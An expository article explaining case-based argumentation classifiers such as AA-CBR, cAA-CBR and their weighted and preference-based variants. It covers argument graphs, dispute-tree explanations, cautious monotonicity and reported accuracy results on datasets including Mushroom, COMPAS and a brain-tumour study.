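# Classifiers that decide by attack and support between training cases

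## Background: cases, arguments and explanations

A case-based argumentation classifier is a machine-learning model that keeps some of its labelled training examples and uses them as arguments to classify new inputs. Each stored example is an argument for its own label. It attacks stored examples with a different label and, in more recent versions, supports examples with the same one. The new input attacks the stored examples that do not apply to it, which weakens or removes them, and the remaining arguments determine the predicted class. The method combines two older branches of artificial intelligence: case-based reasoning, which solves new problems using past ones, and computational argumentation, which studies how a computer can draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. It is attractive because a person can, at least in principle, trace a prediction back to particular examples and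 see which of them attacked which.

### Classifiers, features and labels

A classifier is a program that assigns a description of something to one of a fixed set of classes. Its builders usually start from training data, which are examples whose correct class is already known. That class is the example's label, and the properties in the description are its features. Iris, an old public dataset, holds 150 flowers in three classes, with four measurements for each flower. Mushroom, another old public dataset, holds 8,124 mushrooms, labelled poisonous or edible, with 117 yes-or-no features. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, tried a case-based argumentation classifier on both. For Mushroom, they trained on 200 randomly chosen examples, used another 50 for checks during development, and measured accuracy on the remaining 7,874.

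In this field, a case is a labelled training example that serves as an argument. The cases in the argument graph form the casebase, which may hold all the training data or a small selection of it. A case's characterisation is its description without the label. A new case is an input that still needs a label.

Yes-or-no features suit mushrooms but not photographs. A raw photograph is a long list of pixel values, and nearly all of them change if a ship moves slightly to the left, even though it is the same ship. Most current systems therefore pass the image through a neural network, a long sequence of simple numerical operations whose settings (parameters) are gradually corrected during training. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into a score for each class. A feature extractor is a network, or part of one, that produces the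 shorter list for another procedure to use. After successful training, two photographs of ships should have similar lists, but the individual numbers have no names and need not correspond to parts such as a mast or a wheel.

Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, use a network in this way for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of subjects such as ships and trucks. They write that people find it hard to understand how deep networks (networks with many layers) reach their predictions because the networks have so many parameters, training shapes the features and the final classification together, and there is often no explicit reasoning step to inspect.

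### When similar cases disagree

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by recalling similar past problems and reusing their solutions. For example, a letting agent prices a flat by looking up comparable flats, and a lawyer argues from precedent.

The *k*-nearest neighbours method is one of the simplest case-based classifiers. The program stores the training examples and measures the distance from the new case to each of them. It then takes the *k* closest examples and returns their most common label. With *k* = 1, it returns the label of the closest example. The builder has to choose *k* and a distance measure, and both choices can change the answer.

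When the nearest neighbours have conflicting labels, the method chooses the most common one. Suppose that *k* is 3 and that the neighbours of a new mushroom are two edible ones and one poisonous one. The method labels the new mushroom edible. But the poisonous neighbour may share an informative feature with the new mushroom that both edible neighbours lack, in which case it is probably the better guide. Counting labels cannot represent one example being a reason to disregard another, and giving closer neighbours more weight only changes the totals.

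The same gap appears when the neighbours serve as an explanation. Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016), note that these systems commonly explain an outcome by showing the most similar past cases. Including the conflicting cases shows the user evidence on both sides, but may not make clear why one outcome was chosen. Showing only the closest case is tidier, but leaves out evidence behind the result if the program used several neighbours. Čyras and colleagues propose treating the disagreeing cases as arguments and explaining the outcome by the objections and replies among them.

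### Argument graphs and defence

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced these graphs. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The evaluation depends only on the arguments' positions in the graph, not on their content, so the same rules apply to a political quarrel, a medical consultation or a set of training examples.

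A newsroom discussion, which Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, use as an illustration, supplies a graph of three arguments:

- A: the information is important, so we must publish it.
- B: it concerns a private person who has not agreed to publication.
- C: that person is a minister, and therefore a public person.

B attacks A, and C attacks B, so C defends A. C only counters an objection and adds no separate reason to think the information is important.

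Dung formalizes this idea by calling an argument acceptable with respect to a set of arguments *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. In a finite graph, the grounded extension can be found by accepting every argument that has no attackers, then repeatedly adding every argument that the accepted ones defend until there are no more to add. In the newsroom example, this procedure first accepts C because nothing attacks it, then accepts A because C defends it. It does not accept B.

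Somebody may then object that the minister has resigned (D), which attacks C. So far D has no attackers and it defends B, so the argument for publishing (A) is defeated. Somebody else replies that the head of the government refused the resignation (E). E attacks D and so defends C, and C again defends A. In a single chain like this one, each added argument reverses the verdict on A.

Sometimes two arguments conflict and neither wins. Dung's example is a pair of arguments about Richard Nixon: he was a Republican and so not a pacifist, and he was a Quaker and so a pacifist. Each attacks the other and no other argument defends either one, so the grounded extension is empty. Two training examples with different labels would be in the same position if each attacked the other. To reach a decision from them, a classifier needs a reason to let only one attack the other.

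Specificity is a natural candidate for deciding between conflicting arguments. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a bag of beans from which somebody has learned that the beans are white and that the small ones are black. For a small bean, the argument for black is more specific, so it wins. If wrinkled beans from the bag are green, a bean that is both small and wrinkled creates a dilemma, because both special rules defeat the general one and neither is more specific than the other. Classifiers built from cases rely on a similar ordering, which their developers call exceptionality, where a more exceptional case acts on a less exceptional one. Such orderings can decide many conflicts but still leave some pairs undecided.

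### Support and degrees of strength

Dung's framework contains only attacks. Other researchers added support later, and in 2004 Amgoud and colleagues set out a general framework in which support is a relation independent of attack. Their newsroom example has a sixth argument, F: the information concerns a public health problem, so it is important. F supports A directly and would do so even if nobody had raised an objection, whereas C has a function only because B exists.

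The difference shows up clearly once arguments have degrees of strength instead of being simply in or out. One of the rules in the same paper gives each argument a value between −1 and 1:

value = 1/(1 + *d*) − 1/(1 + *s*)

Here *d* is the total over the direct attackers and *s* the total over the direct supporters. An attacker or supporter with value *v* contributes (*v* + 1)/2 to its total. An argument that nothing attacks or supports has the value 0. Along the newsroom chain, E therefore gets 0, D gets −1/3, C gets −1/4 and B gets −3/11. With F in place, the argument for publishing gets 1/15, just above neutral. Without F it would get −4/15. Under this rule, defending an argument only weakens the attacks on it, so an argument with no supporters can never rise above 0, however well it is defended.

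What support means has remained a matter of dispute. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, compare three readings:

- On the deductive reading, accepting the supporter commits one to accepting what it supports.
- On the necessary reading, one cannot accept the supported argument without its supporter.
- On the evidential reading, ordinary arguments stand only if their support traces back to arguments that need none.

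The choice affects which conclusions follow. For example, an honours degree may support the award of a scholarship. If the degree is a necessary condition, a bad mark that rules out honours also rules out the scholarship. If students with modest incomes can qualify without honours, the bad mark does not rule out the scholarship.

The weighted classifiers largely avoid this dispute because they treat support as a quantity. They use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), in which each argument starts with a base score, attacks lower its strength and supports raise it. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) classes QBAFs as frameworks in which arguments are accepted to a degree, usually between 0 and 1.

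### Explanations and faithfulness

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, use "explanation" to mean the details and reasons that underlie an automated system's functioning and outputs. They hold that an explanation should answer someone's question. A person with a basket of mushrooms might ask why the program returned "poisonous", why it did not return "edible", or what would have to be different for the answer to change. Argumentation seems well suited to explaining why a system chose one class over another because, as Kakas and Michael point out, an acceptable argument comes with replies to the arguments for competing conclusions, and those replies are reasons to prefer it.

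Developers can explain a model's output in two broad ways. They can apply a separate procedure to an opaque model afterwards, such as one that scores how much each pixel influenced the output, or they can build a model whose own computation a person can read. A small decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, is an example of the second, because the answers along the path to a class are the steps that produced the classification.

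An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model computed to reach its prediction. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. Suppose a neural network classifies a photograph as a ship, and a separate program then displays three similar ships from the training data. The display may well convince the user, but it is unfaithful because the network calculated its answer from its parameters and the new photograph. Deleting the three pictures from the stored training data would not change that answer. The same pictures would faithfully explain the prediction of a three-nearest-neighbours classifier, which decides by counting their labels. If they were deleted, other neighbours would take their place and might change the result.

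A faithful explanation can still be impossible to use, as a printout of every multiplication inside a neural network would be. It can also report a bad reason for a wrong answer. And a model may have one part that is easy to follow and another that is not, as when a neural network supplies the features and a readable procedure combines them. An argument graph therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other model. For related reasons, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues reject the idea that a modern reasoning system is explainable just because it works with symbols.

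### The line of work

Čyras, Satoh and Toni introduced abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, or AA-CBR, in 2016, as a method with only attacks and two possible outcomes. Čyras and Toni were then at Imperial College London and Satoh at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The original inspiration was legal, according to *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021), and later versions predicted whether bills would pass the UK Parliament. A 2024 variant let users rank features by importance, and *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) added support between cases. Gould and Toni, both at Imperial, published two larger changes. Their Gradual AA-CBR (2025) uses learned weights and handles more than two classes, and *Deep Arguing* (2026) adds deep networks and a small, selected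 casebase. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to images and shares two authors with those papers. Most of the evidence about these classifiers comes from one group at Imperial and its collaborators, who both designed and tested the methods. Work from other institutions often involves the same people. For example, Fungwacharakorn, Paulino-Passos, Satoh and colleagues (2025), who apply a different way of evaluating arguments to AA-CBR, are based in Tokyo, in Groningen and at the company Thomson Reuters.

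## Deciding with attacks alone

In AA-CBR, the attack-only method, one past case can attack another only if the attacker is more specific. If no two cases have identical features, two conflicting cases never attack each other, so the stalemate in Dung's Nixon example cannot arise. The original version uses yes-or-no features and two outcomes, written + and −.

### Building the graph and reading off the outcome

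Each past case consists of a set of features and an outcome. The user chooses one of the two outcomes as the default, which is assumed unless there is a reason against it. The graph contains one argument for each past case, one for the new case, and a default argument, which has the default outcome and no features.

A past case attacks another past case, or the default argument, if it meets three conditions:

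- The two have different outcomes.
- The attacker has all the features of its target and at least one more.
- No past case with the attacker's outcome lies between them, having all the target's features and some, but not all, of the attacker's extra ones.

The second condition is the simplest form of exceptionality (later versions allow other orderings). The third is minimality, which means that only the least specific case that can make the attack does so.

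The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks. These irrelevance attacks are final, because nothing attacks the new case.

The program then computes the grounded extension in rounds. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers, which always include the new case, and then repeatedly adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend. It predicts the default outcome if the accepted set contains the default argument, and the other outcome if not. Since an attacking case always has more features than its target, attacks cannot form a cycle, and every argument ends up either accepted or attacked by an accepted argument.

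### Bob's spare room

Čyras and colleagues illustrate the method with Bob, who wants to rent out a room for between £800 and £900 a month and asks whether that is reasonable. The outcome + means that a room rents within this range, and − means that it rents for less or more. The default is +, reflecting what Bob hopes. His room is small (S), with an en-suite bathroom (E), in an open-plan flat (O), in a building with a gym (G), so the new case is {S, E, O, G}. There are three past cases:

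- ({S}, −): a small room that rents for less.
- ({S, E}, +): a small room with an en-suite bathroom that rents within the range.
- ({S, O}, +): a small room in an open-plan flat that rents within the range.

The case ({S}, −) attacks the default argument, and the other two past cases, ({S, E}, +) and ({S, O}, +), both attack ({S}, −). The new case attacks nothing, because Bob's room has every feature that appears in the past cases. In the first round, the program accepts ({S, E}, +), ({S, O}, +) and the new case. In the second round, it accepts the default argument, because accepted cases now attack that argument's only attacker. The prediction is +, so Bob's price is reasonable.

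Suppose the casebase also contains ({S, E, O}, −), a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat that rents outside the range. This case attacks both ({S, E}, +) and ({S, O}, +). It does not attack the default argument, because ({S}, −) lies between them. The first round now accepts only the new case and ({S, E, O}, −). The second round accepts ({S}, −), because ({S, E, O}, −) attacks both of its attackers. The default argument has an accepted attacker and no accepted defender, so it is not accepted and the prediction changes to −.

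A fifth case, ({S, E, O, M}, +), shows what irrelevance attacks do. Its room is like the last one but is next to a motorway (M), and its rent is within Bob's range. This case attacks ({S, E, O}, −) and would restore the default prediction if nothing attacked it. But Bob's room is not next to a motorway, so the new case attacks the fifth case as irrelevant, and the prediction remains −.

### Dispute trees

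A dispute tree presents the same computation as an exchange between a proponent, who defends the default outcome, and an opponent. The proponent opens with the default argument. Under each of the proponent's arguments, the tree lists every attacker as an objection from the opponent. Under each objection it gives at most one reply. For Bob's original three cases, one tree is

(∅, +) ← ({S}, −) ← ({S, E}, +)

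where ∅ stands for the empty set of features and each arrow points from an attacker to its target. In words: the price is reasonable by default, a small room rented for less, but an en-suite bathroom made up for the size. The opponent has no further objection. A second tree, equally good, uses the open-plan flat in place of the bathroom. With the fourth case in the casebase, the tree continues for one more step and ends with the opponent:

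(∅, +) ← ({S}, −) ← ({S, E}, +) ← ({S, E, O}, −)

An explanation of the default outcome must contain a reply to every objection, while an explanation of the other outcome ends with an objection that has no reply in the graph. Čyras and colleagues prove that one of the two always exists. Each step among the past cases adds at least one feature, so a line of argument cannot have more such steps than there are features.

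Trees can still contain many irrelevant cases. A past case that shares no feature with the new one may attack the default argument, and the tree must then include both that past case and the new case's attack on it. Čyras and colleagues therefore define lean explanations, which leave such cases out.

A tree can also suggest what would change the prediction. In another of their examples, Alice wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. One past case, ({E}, −), counts against her. Another, ({S, E, H}, +), would counter it, but that room has high-speed internet (H) and Alice's does not, so the new case attacks it. If she installed high-speed internet, this attack would disappear and the prediction would become +. The suggestion is reliable as a statement about the model, but it is much weaker evidence about what tenants will pay for, because it rests on one past room with high-speed internet.

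### What the nearest cases settle

A past case is nearest to the new case if the new case has all of its features and no other past case that meets this condition has those same features plus others. With four past cases, Bob's only nearest case is ({S, E, O}, −). Čyras and colleagues prove that when there is exactly one nearest case, the prediction is that case's outcome, whichever outcome is the default. Paulino-Passos and Toni extend the result to any number of nearest cases with the same outcome in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020). Their proof also covers the minimality condition, which the 2016 proof does not address.

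The proof shows that every past case in the accepted set has the same outcome as the nearest cases. Suppose that this outcome is −, and consider the first + case that the program accepts. The new case must have all of the + case's features, because otherwise the new case would attack it. Since the + case is not one of the nearest cases, some nearest case, with outcome −, has all of its features and more. Among the − cases that are more specific than the + case and have no features that this nearest case lacks, a least specific one meets all three conditions for attacking the + case. The program can accept the + case only if an argument it accepted earlier attacks this attacker. The new case does not, because it has all of the attacker's features. Only another + case could, and the program has not accepted one yet, so it can never accept a first + case.

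If the default is +, the program rejects the default argument for the same reason, and the prediction is −. If the default is −, all of its attackers are + cases. The program accepts none of them, so an accepted argument attacks each one. The program therefore accepts the default argument, and the prediction is again −.

This resembles the one-nearest-neighbour rule, except that the deciding case need not be the one at the smallest distance. The method excludes any past case that has a feature the new case lacks, however similar the two are otherwise. A past case with only one feature can decide a new case with fifty if no other past case applies.

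The method also has no *k* to choose. Čyras and colleagues show that the grounded extension contains every nearest case, whereas a fixed *k* may leave some out. The method doesn't count votes either. In Bob's four-case problem, ({S, E, O}, −) differs from his room in one feature, the two + cases differ in two, and ({S}, −) differs in three. Three-nearest-neighbours therefore predicts + by two votes to one, but AA-CBR predicts − because the closest case attacks both + cases.

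When the nearest cases disagree, the choice of default can decide the outcome, and the prediction is then the opposite of the default. Take a new case {A, B, C} and two past cases, ({A}, +) and ({B}, −), neither of which attacks the other. If the default is −, ({A}, +) attacks it and nothing attacks ({A}, +) in turn, so the prediction is +. If the default is +, ({B}, −) attacks it unanswered and the prediction is −. Čyras and colleagues describe this as a burden of proof on whoever argues for the default. The default should therefore usually be the outcome that needs the stronger justification. In a mushroom classifier, that outcome is "edible", and making it the default means that one unanswered attack from a poisonous case is enough to predict "poisonous".

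### Contradictory labels

The 2016 definition excludes casebases in which two cases have the same features and different outcomes. Real datasets often contain such pairs, because of an error or because the features omit whatever distinguished the two cases. A later, more general definition allows these pairs by letting such cases attack each other.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) show the effect in a toy criminal court whose default is "not guilty". Two past defendants committed homicide, and the court convicted one and acquitted the other. A third defendant has now committed homicide. The two past cases attack each other, and the conviction also attacks the default argument. The program accepts neither past case, so nothing defends the default argument. It therefore predicts "guilty" because of the contradiction between the past cases, without accepting any case for conviction.

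### Storing a prediction can change other predictions

A different fault appears when a prediction goes back into the casebase as a new past case. One would expect this to change nothing, since the classifier already drew that conclusion. Logicians call the property cautious monotonicity: adding a conclusion to the premises does not remove any other conclusion. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that AA-CBR lacks it, using a larger version of the same court. The default is still "not guilty", and there are four past cases:

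- homicide: guilty
- homicide in self-defence: not guilty
- defamation: guilty
- defamation by a true allegation: not guilty

Defendant 1 committed homicide in self-defence and defamed somebody. The prediction is "guilty", because no applicable case attacks the defamation conviction. Defendant 2 did the same, except that the allegation was true. Both acquittals now apply and together they attack both convictions, so the prediction is "not guilty".

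Suppose the court tries Defendant 1 first, convicts as predicted, and adds the case to the casebase. The stored case has all the features of the self-defence acquittal plus defamation, so it attacks that acquittal. The homicide conviction then has no effective attacker, and the prediction for Defendant 2 becomes "guilty". The stored case records the verdict but not the reason for it, so it counts against the plea of self-defence even though Defendant 1 was guilty because of the defamation.

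In *Evaluating Novel Arguments in Case Models*, Fungwacharakorn, Paulino-Passos and colleagues link the failure to AA-CBR returning an outcome for every input, even when the precedents conflict. Storing a prediction based on conflicting precedents can create new attacks. If the nearest cases all agree, storing the prediction creates no new attacks, because a nearest case with the same outcome already lies between the stored case and any case it might attack. Defendant 1's nearest cases disagree, since they include both the self-defence acquittal and the defamation conviction.

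Paulino-Passos and Toni also found the problem in a real set of 32 US trade-secrets cases, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential information. They constructed two new cases, identical except that the second has one more factor in the defendant's favour. AA-CBR predicts that the plaintiff wins the first and the defendant wins the second. Once the first is added to the casebase, however, it predicts that the plaintiff wins the second too. A lawyer could therefore win both cases for the plaintiff by getting the court to hear them in that order, without offering any new legal reason.

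Their repaired version, cAA-CBR, stores fewer cases. It starts with only the default argument and works through the training data from the least specific cases to the most specific. At each level, it predicts the outcome of every case from the graph built so far, then adds only the cases it got wrong, which they call surprising. In the court example, the graph already predicts "guilty" for Defendant 1, so cAA-CBR never adds that case and the prediction for Defendant 2 does not change. It also leaves out cases that have no chain of attacks leading to the default argument and so cannot affect a prediction.

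The same selection removes contradictory pairs. Because the two cases are at the same level, the graph predicts the same outcome for both, so only the case whose outcome differs from the prediction enters the graph. In the homicide example, the conviction enters. The prediction is still "guilty", but now an accepted case supports it.

Paulino-Passos and Toni describe this as tolerance of noise. It guarantees that whenever the program departs from the default, it has an accepted case for doing so, but it does not make the label more likely to be correct. The program keeps any case that contradicts the graph built so far, and a mislabelled case can easily do that. Because the casebase is a set, a hundred identical acquittals would count no more than one. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave an empirical comparison of the two versions to future work, and note that the formal properties do not necessarily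 improve accuracy.

### Similar cases and similar outcomes

It is also debatable whether a case-based method should be cautiously monotonic at all. In *Towards a Principle-Based Approach for Case-Based Reasoning*, Amgoud and Beuselinck (2022) examine several precise versions of the assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes. They show that some of the resulting principles conflict with standard rules for reasoning from incomplete information, and conclude that case-based reasoning is a different form of reasoning.

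One of these principles, strong coherence, is incompatible with cautious monotonicity. A casebase is strongly coherent if, for every pair of cases, the outcomes are at least as similar as the inputs. A method satisfies the principle if adding one of its predictions to a strongly coherent casebase always leaves the casebase strongly coherent.

Strong coherence is a demanding condition, and the paper's own example about student marks violates it. One student has 20 in all four courses and the overall grade "excellent". Another has 20, 20, 15 and 15 and the grade "good". The similarity of the marks is 0.75, but the similarity of the grades is only 2/3. On a scale with four grades, the casebase could satisfy strong coherence only if both students had the same grade, although their marks differ.

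The condition is even stricter with two outcomes. If opposite outcomes have similarity 0, any two cases with opposite outcomes must also have inputs with similarity 0. Bob's casebase violates this condition under any measure that assigns some similarity to inputs that share a feature, because ({S}, −) and ({S, E}, +) are both small rooms. AA-CBR is designed to handle such pairs, so the incompatibility is a weak reason to give up cautious monotonicity here. It does show that no method can have both properties in general, and that cAA-CBR has to give up strong coherence.

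### Features that favour one side

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, object that AA-CBR treats features as either present or absent, while many applications have features with several values. They also object that it does not record whether a feature favours one outcome or the other, which is often known.

The second omission can make AA-CBR discard useful precedents. Suppose a university admitted an applicant with a high exam score, a weak reference and no research experience. A new applicant has the same score and an equally weak reference, but does have research experience. The earlier decision is a strong argument for admission, since the university accepted someone with one more weakness. AA-CBR discards it because the new applicant lacks the feature "no research experience".

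The same omission causes AA-CBR to miss some contradictions. If a university rejects a stronger applicant and admits a weaker one, AA-CBR detects no contradiction unless their features are identical.

Paulino-Passos and Toni faced this problem in their trade-secrets study, where every factor favours one side. They replaced each decided case with a set of cases, one for each possible selection of the loser's factors, and kept all the winner's factors in each. The precedent then still applies when some of the loser's factors are missing. But a case with ten factors for the losing side becomes 1,024 cases, and they do not offer this as a practical solution for large casebases.

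Prakken and Ratsma instead use precedents to argue about a prediction that another model has already made. Their method needs only the training data and the model's outputs. The proponent defends the prediction by citing a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. The opponent can cite a past case with the opposite outcome, or point out that the new case lacks a factor that supported the outcome in the proponent's case or has an extra factor against it. The proponent can reply that another factor replaces the missing one or cancels the harmful one.

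In their trade-secrets example, the plaintiff in the cited case won after the defendant obtained the secret by deception. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee, and the product can be reverse-engineered. The proponent answers that bribery is as questionable as deception, and that the information in the earlier case could also be obtained elsewhere, much as reverse engineering allows in the new one. The finished exchange lists the assumptions under which the precedent would settle the new case. Van Woerkom (2022) and others have continued this work by treating training data as a body of case law.

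Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on the Mushroom data, Churn (records of telecom customers who stayed or left), and graduate admissions data. They treated each case in turn as the new case and the rest as possible precedents. In the table, a case is consistent if no case at least as favourable to its outcome had the opposite outcome. A justification is trivial if the cited precedent has no relevant difference from the new case.

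| Dataset | Cases | Consistent cases | Average number of equally good precedents | Trivial justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 98.8% | 82 | 99.8% |
| Churn | 7,032 | 48.4% | 77 | 91.5% |
| Admission | 500 | 79.8% | 106 | 92.0% |

The exchange of objections and replies was therefore seldom needed, and they acknowledge that the choice of precedent was somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem appeared when they justified the predictions of trained classifiers. On the full Churn data, 96.9% of the correct predictions and 93.5% of the incorrect ones had a trivial justification, so finding a matching precedent barely helps a user judge whether the prediction is right. The gap was much wider on the admissions data, at 95.1% against 68.8%.

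Prakken and Ratsma state that the method justifies a prediction without explaining how the other model reached it. AA-CBR's dispute trees, by contrast, come from the graph that produced the prediction. But the user has to accept that graph as the classifier, along with its restrictions on what a case can be.

### Limits of the attack-only method

The decision rule depends only on whether a single argument is accepted or rejected, so the method can handle only two classes. With three species of iris, rejecting the default would leave two species and no way to choose between them. The user must also pick a default, even when neither outcome is a natural choice. Gradual AA-CBR gives each class its own target argument and compares the final strengths of these arguments.

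The attack-only graph also has no numbers that training could adjust. A gym counts as much as an en-suite bathroom, and an attack from a mislabelled case is as effective as any other. Past cases with the same outcome cannot reinforce one another, because the graph does not represent agreement between them. The weighted methods add supports, base scores and edge weights to address these limits.

The remaining restriction is that every feature must be yes-or-no. To use the petal length of an iris, somebody first has to turn it into statements such as "longer than 2 cm", and the choice of threshold affects which cases count as more specific than others. "Has all the same features and more" has no obvious meaning for the list of numbers that a neural network extracts from a photograph, so the program needs another way to decide which of two cases is more exceptional.

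## Where the ordering of cases comes from

The ordering determines which past cases can attack which, so the same data can produce different graphs and predictions under different orderings. Gradual AA-CBR trains the comparison of cases together with the classifier. Other methods fix the comparison in advance, using the unmodified features, a user's priorities, a decision tree, a separately trained neural network or a language model.

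### Counting every feature equally

The original method uses a subset order, in which one case is more exceptional than another if it has all the other's features and more. This order needs only a list of yes-or-no features for each case, and anyone can check a comparison by eye. However, every feature counts equally, including useless ones. If a mushroom dataset also recorded the day of picking, a poisonous specimen picked on a Monday would not apply to an otherwise identical one picked on a Tuesday.

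The order can also ignore a feature that matters. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, give the example of a simple health assessment. The default outcome is poor health, and there are three past patients:

- regular exercise and a healthy diet: good health
- adequate sleep: good health
- an infection: poor health

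Suppose a new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. The exercise-and-diet case attacks the default argument. The infection case cannot attack the exercise-and-diet case, because it lacks that case's features. The prediction is therefore good health, and the infection does not affect it.

### Ranking the features

A clinician might consider infection and sleep more important than exercise and diet. The obvious remedy is to compare those two features first and use the others only to break ties. The infection case then attacks the exercise-and-diet case, and the prediction becomes poor health.

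However, the same change spoils another prediction. The exercise-and-diet case now lies between the sleep case and the default argument, so minimality stops the sleep case from attacking the default. If a new patient sleeps well and exercises but does not eat well, the new case attacks the exercise-and-diet case as irrelevant, and no other case attacks the default argument. The classifier therefore predicts poor health, although every past patient who slept well or exercised was in good health.

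Gould and colleagues solve this with preference-based AA-CBR. The user supplies several orderings, ranked by importance. A case can attack another with a different outcome if it is more exceptional on the first ordering that separates them. An intermediate case can block the attack only if the attacker is at least as exceptional as the intermediate case on every ordering. The sleep case has neither exercise nor a healthy diet, so the exercise-and-diet case no longer blocks its attack, and the prediction for the second patient becomes good health. They prove that a single ordering cannot always reproduce the resulting graph. They also prove that when the nearest cases disagree, the ones that rank highest under the user's preferences decide the prediction, provided that those top-ranked cases agree and the casebase has no contradictory pairs.

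The method was tested on data from BrainWear, a study in which people with a primary brain tumour wore wrist accelerometers and filled in questionnaires. The task was to predict whether the next MRI scan would show that the disease had progressed or, if there was no later scan, whether the patient had died. The 110 data points came from 31 patients, and each combined one questionnaire with about eight weeks of activity data. Twenty features recorded whether a measure, such as fatigue or time spent walking, had risen or fallen by at least half since the patient's baseline. The casebase held 60 data points, and the other 50 formed the test set. Progression was the default outcome, and activity data ranked above questionnaire answers.

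The ranked version classified 78% of the test points correctly. The subset order and a decision tree each reached 72%, and the simple tie-breaking version reached 60%. Adding the number of earlier scans that had shown progression as a third, lowest-ranked ordering raised the ranked version's accuracy to 80%. A decision tree with the same information reached 75%.

These differences are small, since six percentage points on 50 test points is three predictions. Each patient also contributed several data points, and Gould and colleagues do not say whether any patient's points were in both the casebase and the test set. They did not test the opposite ranking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from putting activity first. The method needs someone to supply a sensible ranking, and they leave choosing one automatically to future work.

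### Thresholds from a decision tree

The brain-tumour study used a threshold of one half to turn measurements into yes-or-no features. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) instead take the thresholds from a decision tree. They train the tree on the labelled data, turn each of its tests into a feature, and describe each case by the tests it passes. They then compare the cases by the subset order, as before.

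In one example, a tree that predicts reoffending uses two tests: age at most 21, and at most three prior offences. A 20-year-old with two priors reoffended, and a 19-year-old with one prior did not. Both people pass both tests, so their cases become a contradictory pair even though their original records differ. The encoding is also asymmetric, because only passing a test counts as a feature. A 35-year-old with seven priors passes neither test, so that case has no features and therefore applies to everybody, including the 19-year-old. The 19-year-old's case does not apply to the 35-year-old. This difference comes from writing the tests as "at most", and nothing about reoffending justifies it.

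Paulino-Passos and Toni tried three ways of handling contradictory cases on COMPAS, a set of US records that includes whether defendants reoffended within two years. Keeping the contradictions gave AA-CBR an accuracy of 49.1%, averaged over trees of different sizes. Removing them gave 57.3%, and merging all the cases with the same features into one case with their most common label gave 64.1%.

With settings chosen on separate validation data, AA-CBR reached 66.3% accuracy on the 6,172 COMPAS records, slightly below the decision tree's 67.5%. On 2,000 simulated applications for a welfare benefit, it reached 99.5%, against 99.6% for the tree. The case graph was therefore no more accurate than the tree, but it was usually smaller. On COMPAS it had 12.6 nodes on average, while the tree had 143, although the tree's size varied greatly between runs. cAA-CBR, which stores only the surprising cases,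 had 8.2.

To explain a single prediction on COMPAS, AA-CBR used a dispute tree with 11.9 nodes on average, counting repeated cases, while a path through the decision tree had 6.2. Dispute trees from cAA-CBR averaged 6.1 nodes. Paulino-Passos and Toni use size as a stand-in for ease of interpretation and leave tests with users to future work.

Merging also means that a node can represent many training cases instead of one. Each COMPAS training set held about 4,900 records, so with 12.6 nodes per graph, a node represents several hundred defendants on average. Tracing a prediction back to a node therefore leads to a group of people who passed the same tests, some of whom may have had the opposite outcome.

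### Selecting features with a neural network

An earlier approach used a network to discard features before building the graph. Cocarascu, Čyras and Toni (2018), in *Explanatory predictions with artificial neural networks and argumentation*, called their version ANNA and tested it on the Mushroom data, which they encoded as 126 yes-or-no features. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from that list. They averaged the weights connecting each feature to the compressed list and kept the 22 features with the highest averages. AA-CBR then used the subset order to compare the shortened cases.

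In one run, the selection reduced 5,000 mushrooms to 306 distinct cases, and 13 logical rules were enough to reproduce the graph's predictions. One poisonous case had ten of the selected features and attacked the default outcome, "edible". An edible case with the same ten features plus broad gills attacked the poisonous one.

With 6,000 training examples, ANNA had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.976. A decision tree on the same 22 features scored 0.762, and a neural network that used the autoencoder's weights scored 0.61. But the tree and the network both scored higher with only 5,000 examples (0.826 and 0.75), which is odd enough to make them doubtful baselines. The autoencoder is also trained without labels, so it gives more weight to features that help to reconstruct a mushroom, whether or not they help to identify a poisonous one.

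Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues, in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, turned ANNA into a general pipeline called DEAr. The developer can use any feature extractor, any partial order (an ordering that may leave some pairs uncompared) and any default argument. The paper's Mushroom results are from 2018, but its tests on images and text were new.

People had already written descriptions of the images, so the program never processed any pixels. The first task was to classify photographs of celebrities as "male" or "female", and the default argument was "wearing lipstick: female". DEAr's accuracy was 89%, against 90% for a decision tree. But under DEAr's definitions, a new case without lipstick attacks that default argument directly, so the program classifies everybody without lipstick as male, regardless of the past cases. On a second set of images,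 the task was to separate people from other objects, and DEAr's accuracy was 94%, against 99% for the decision tree.

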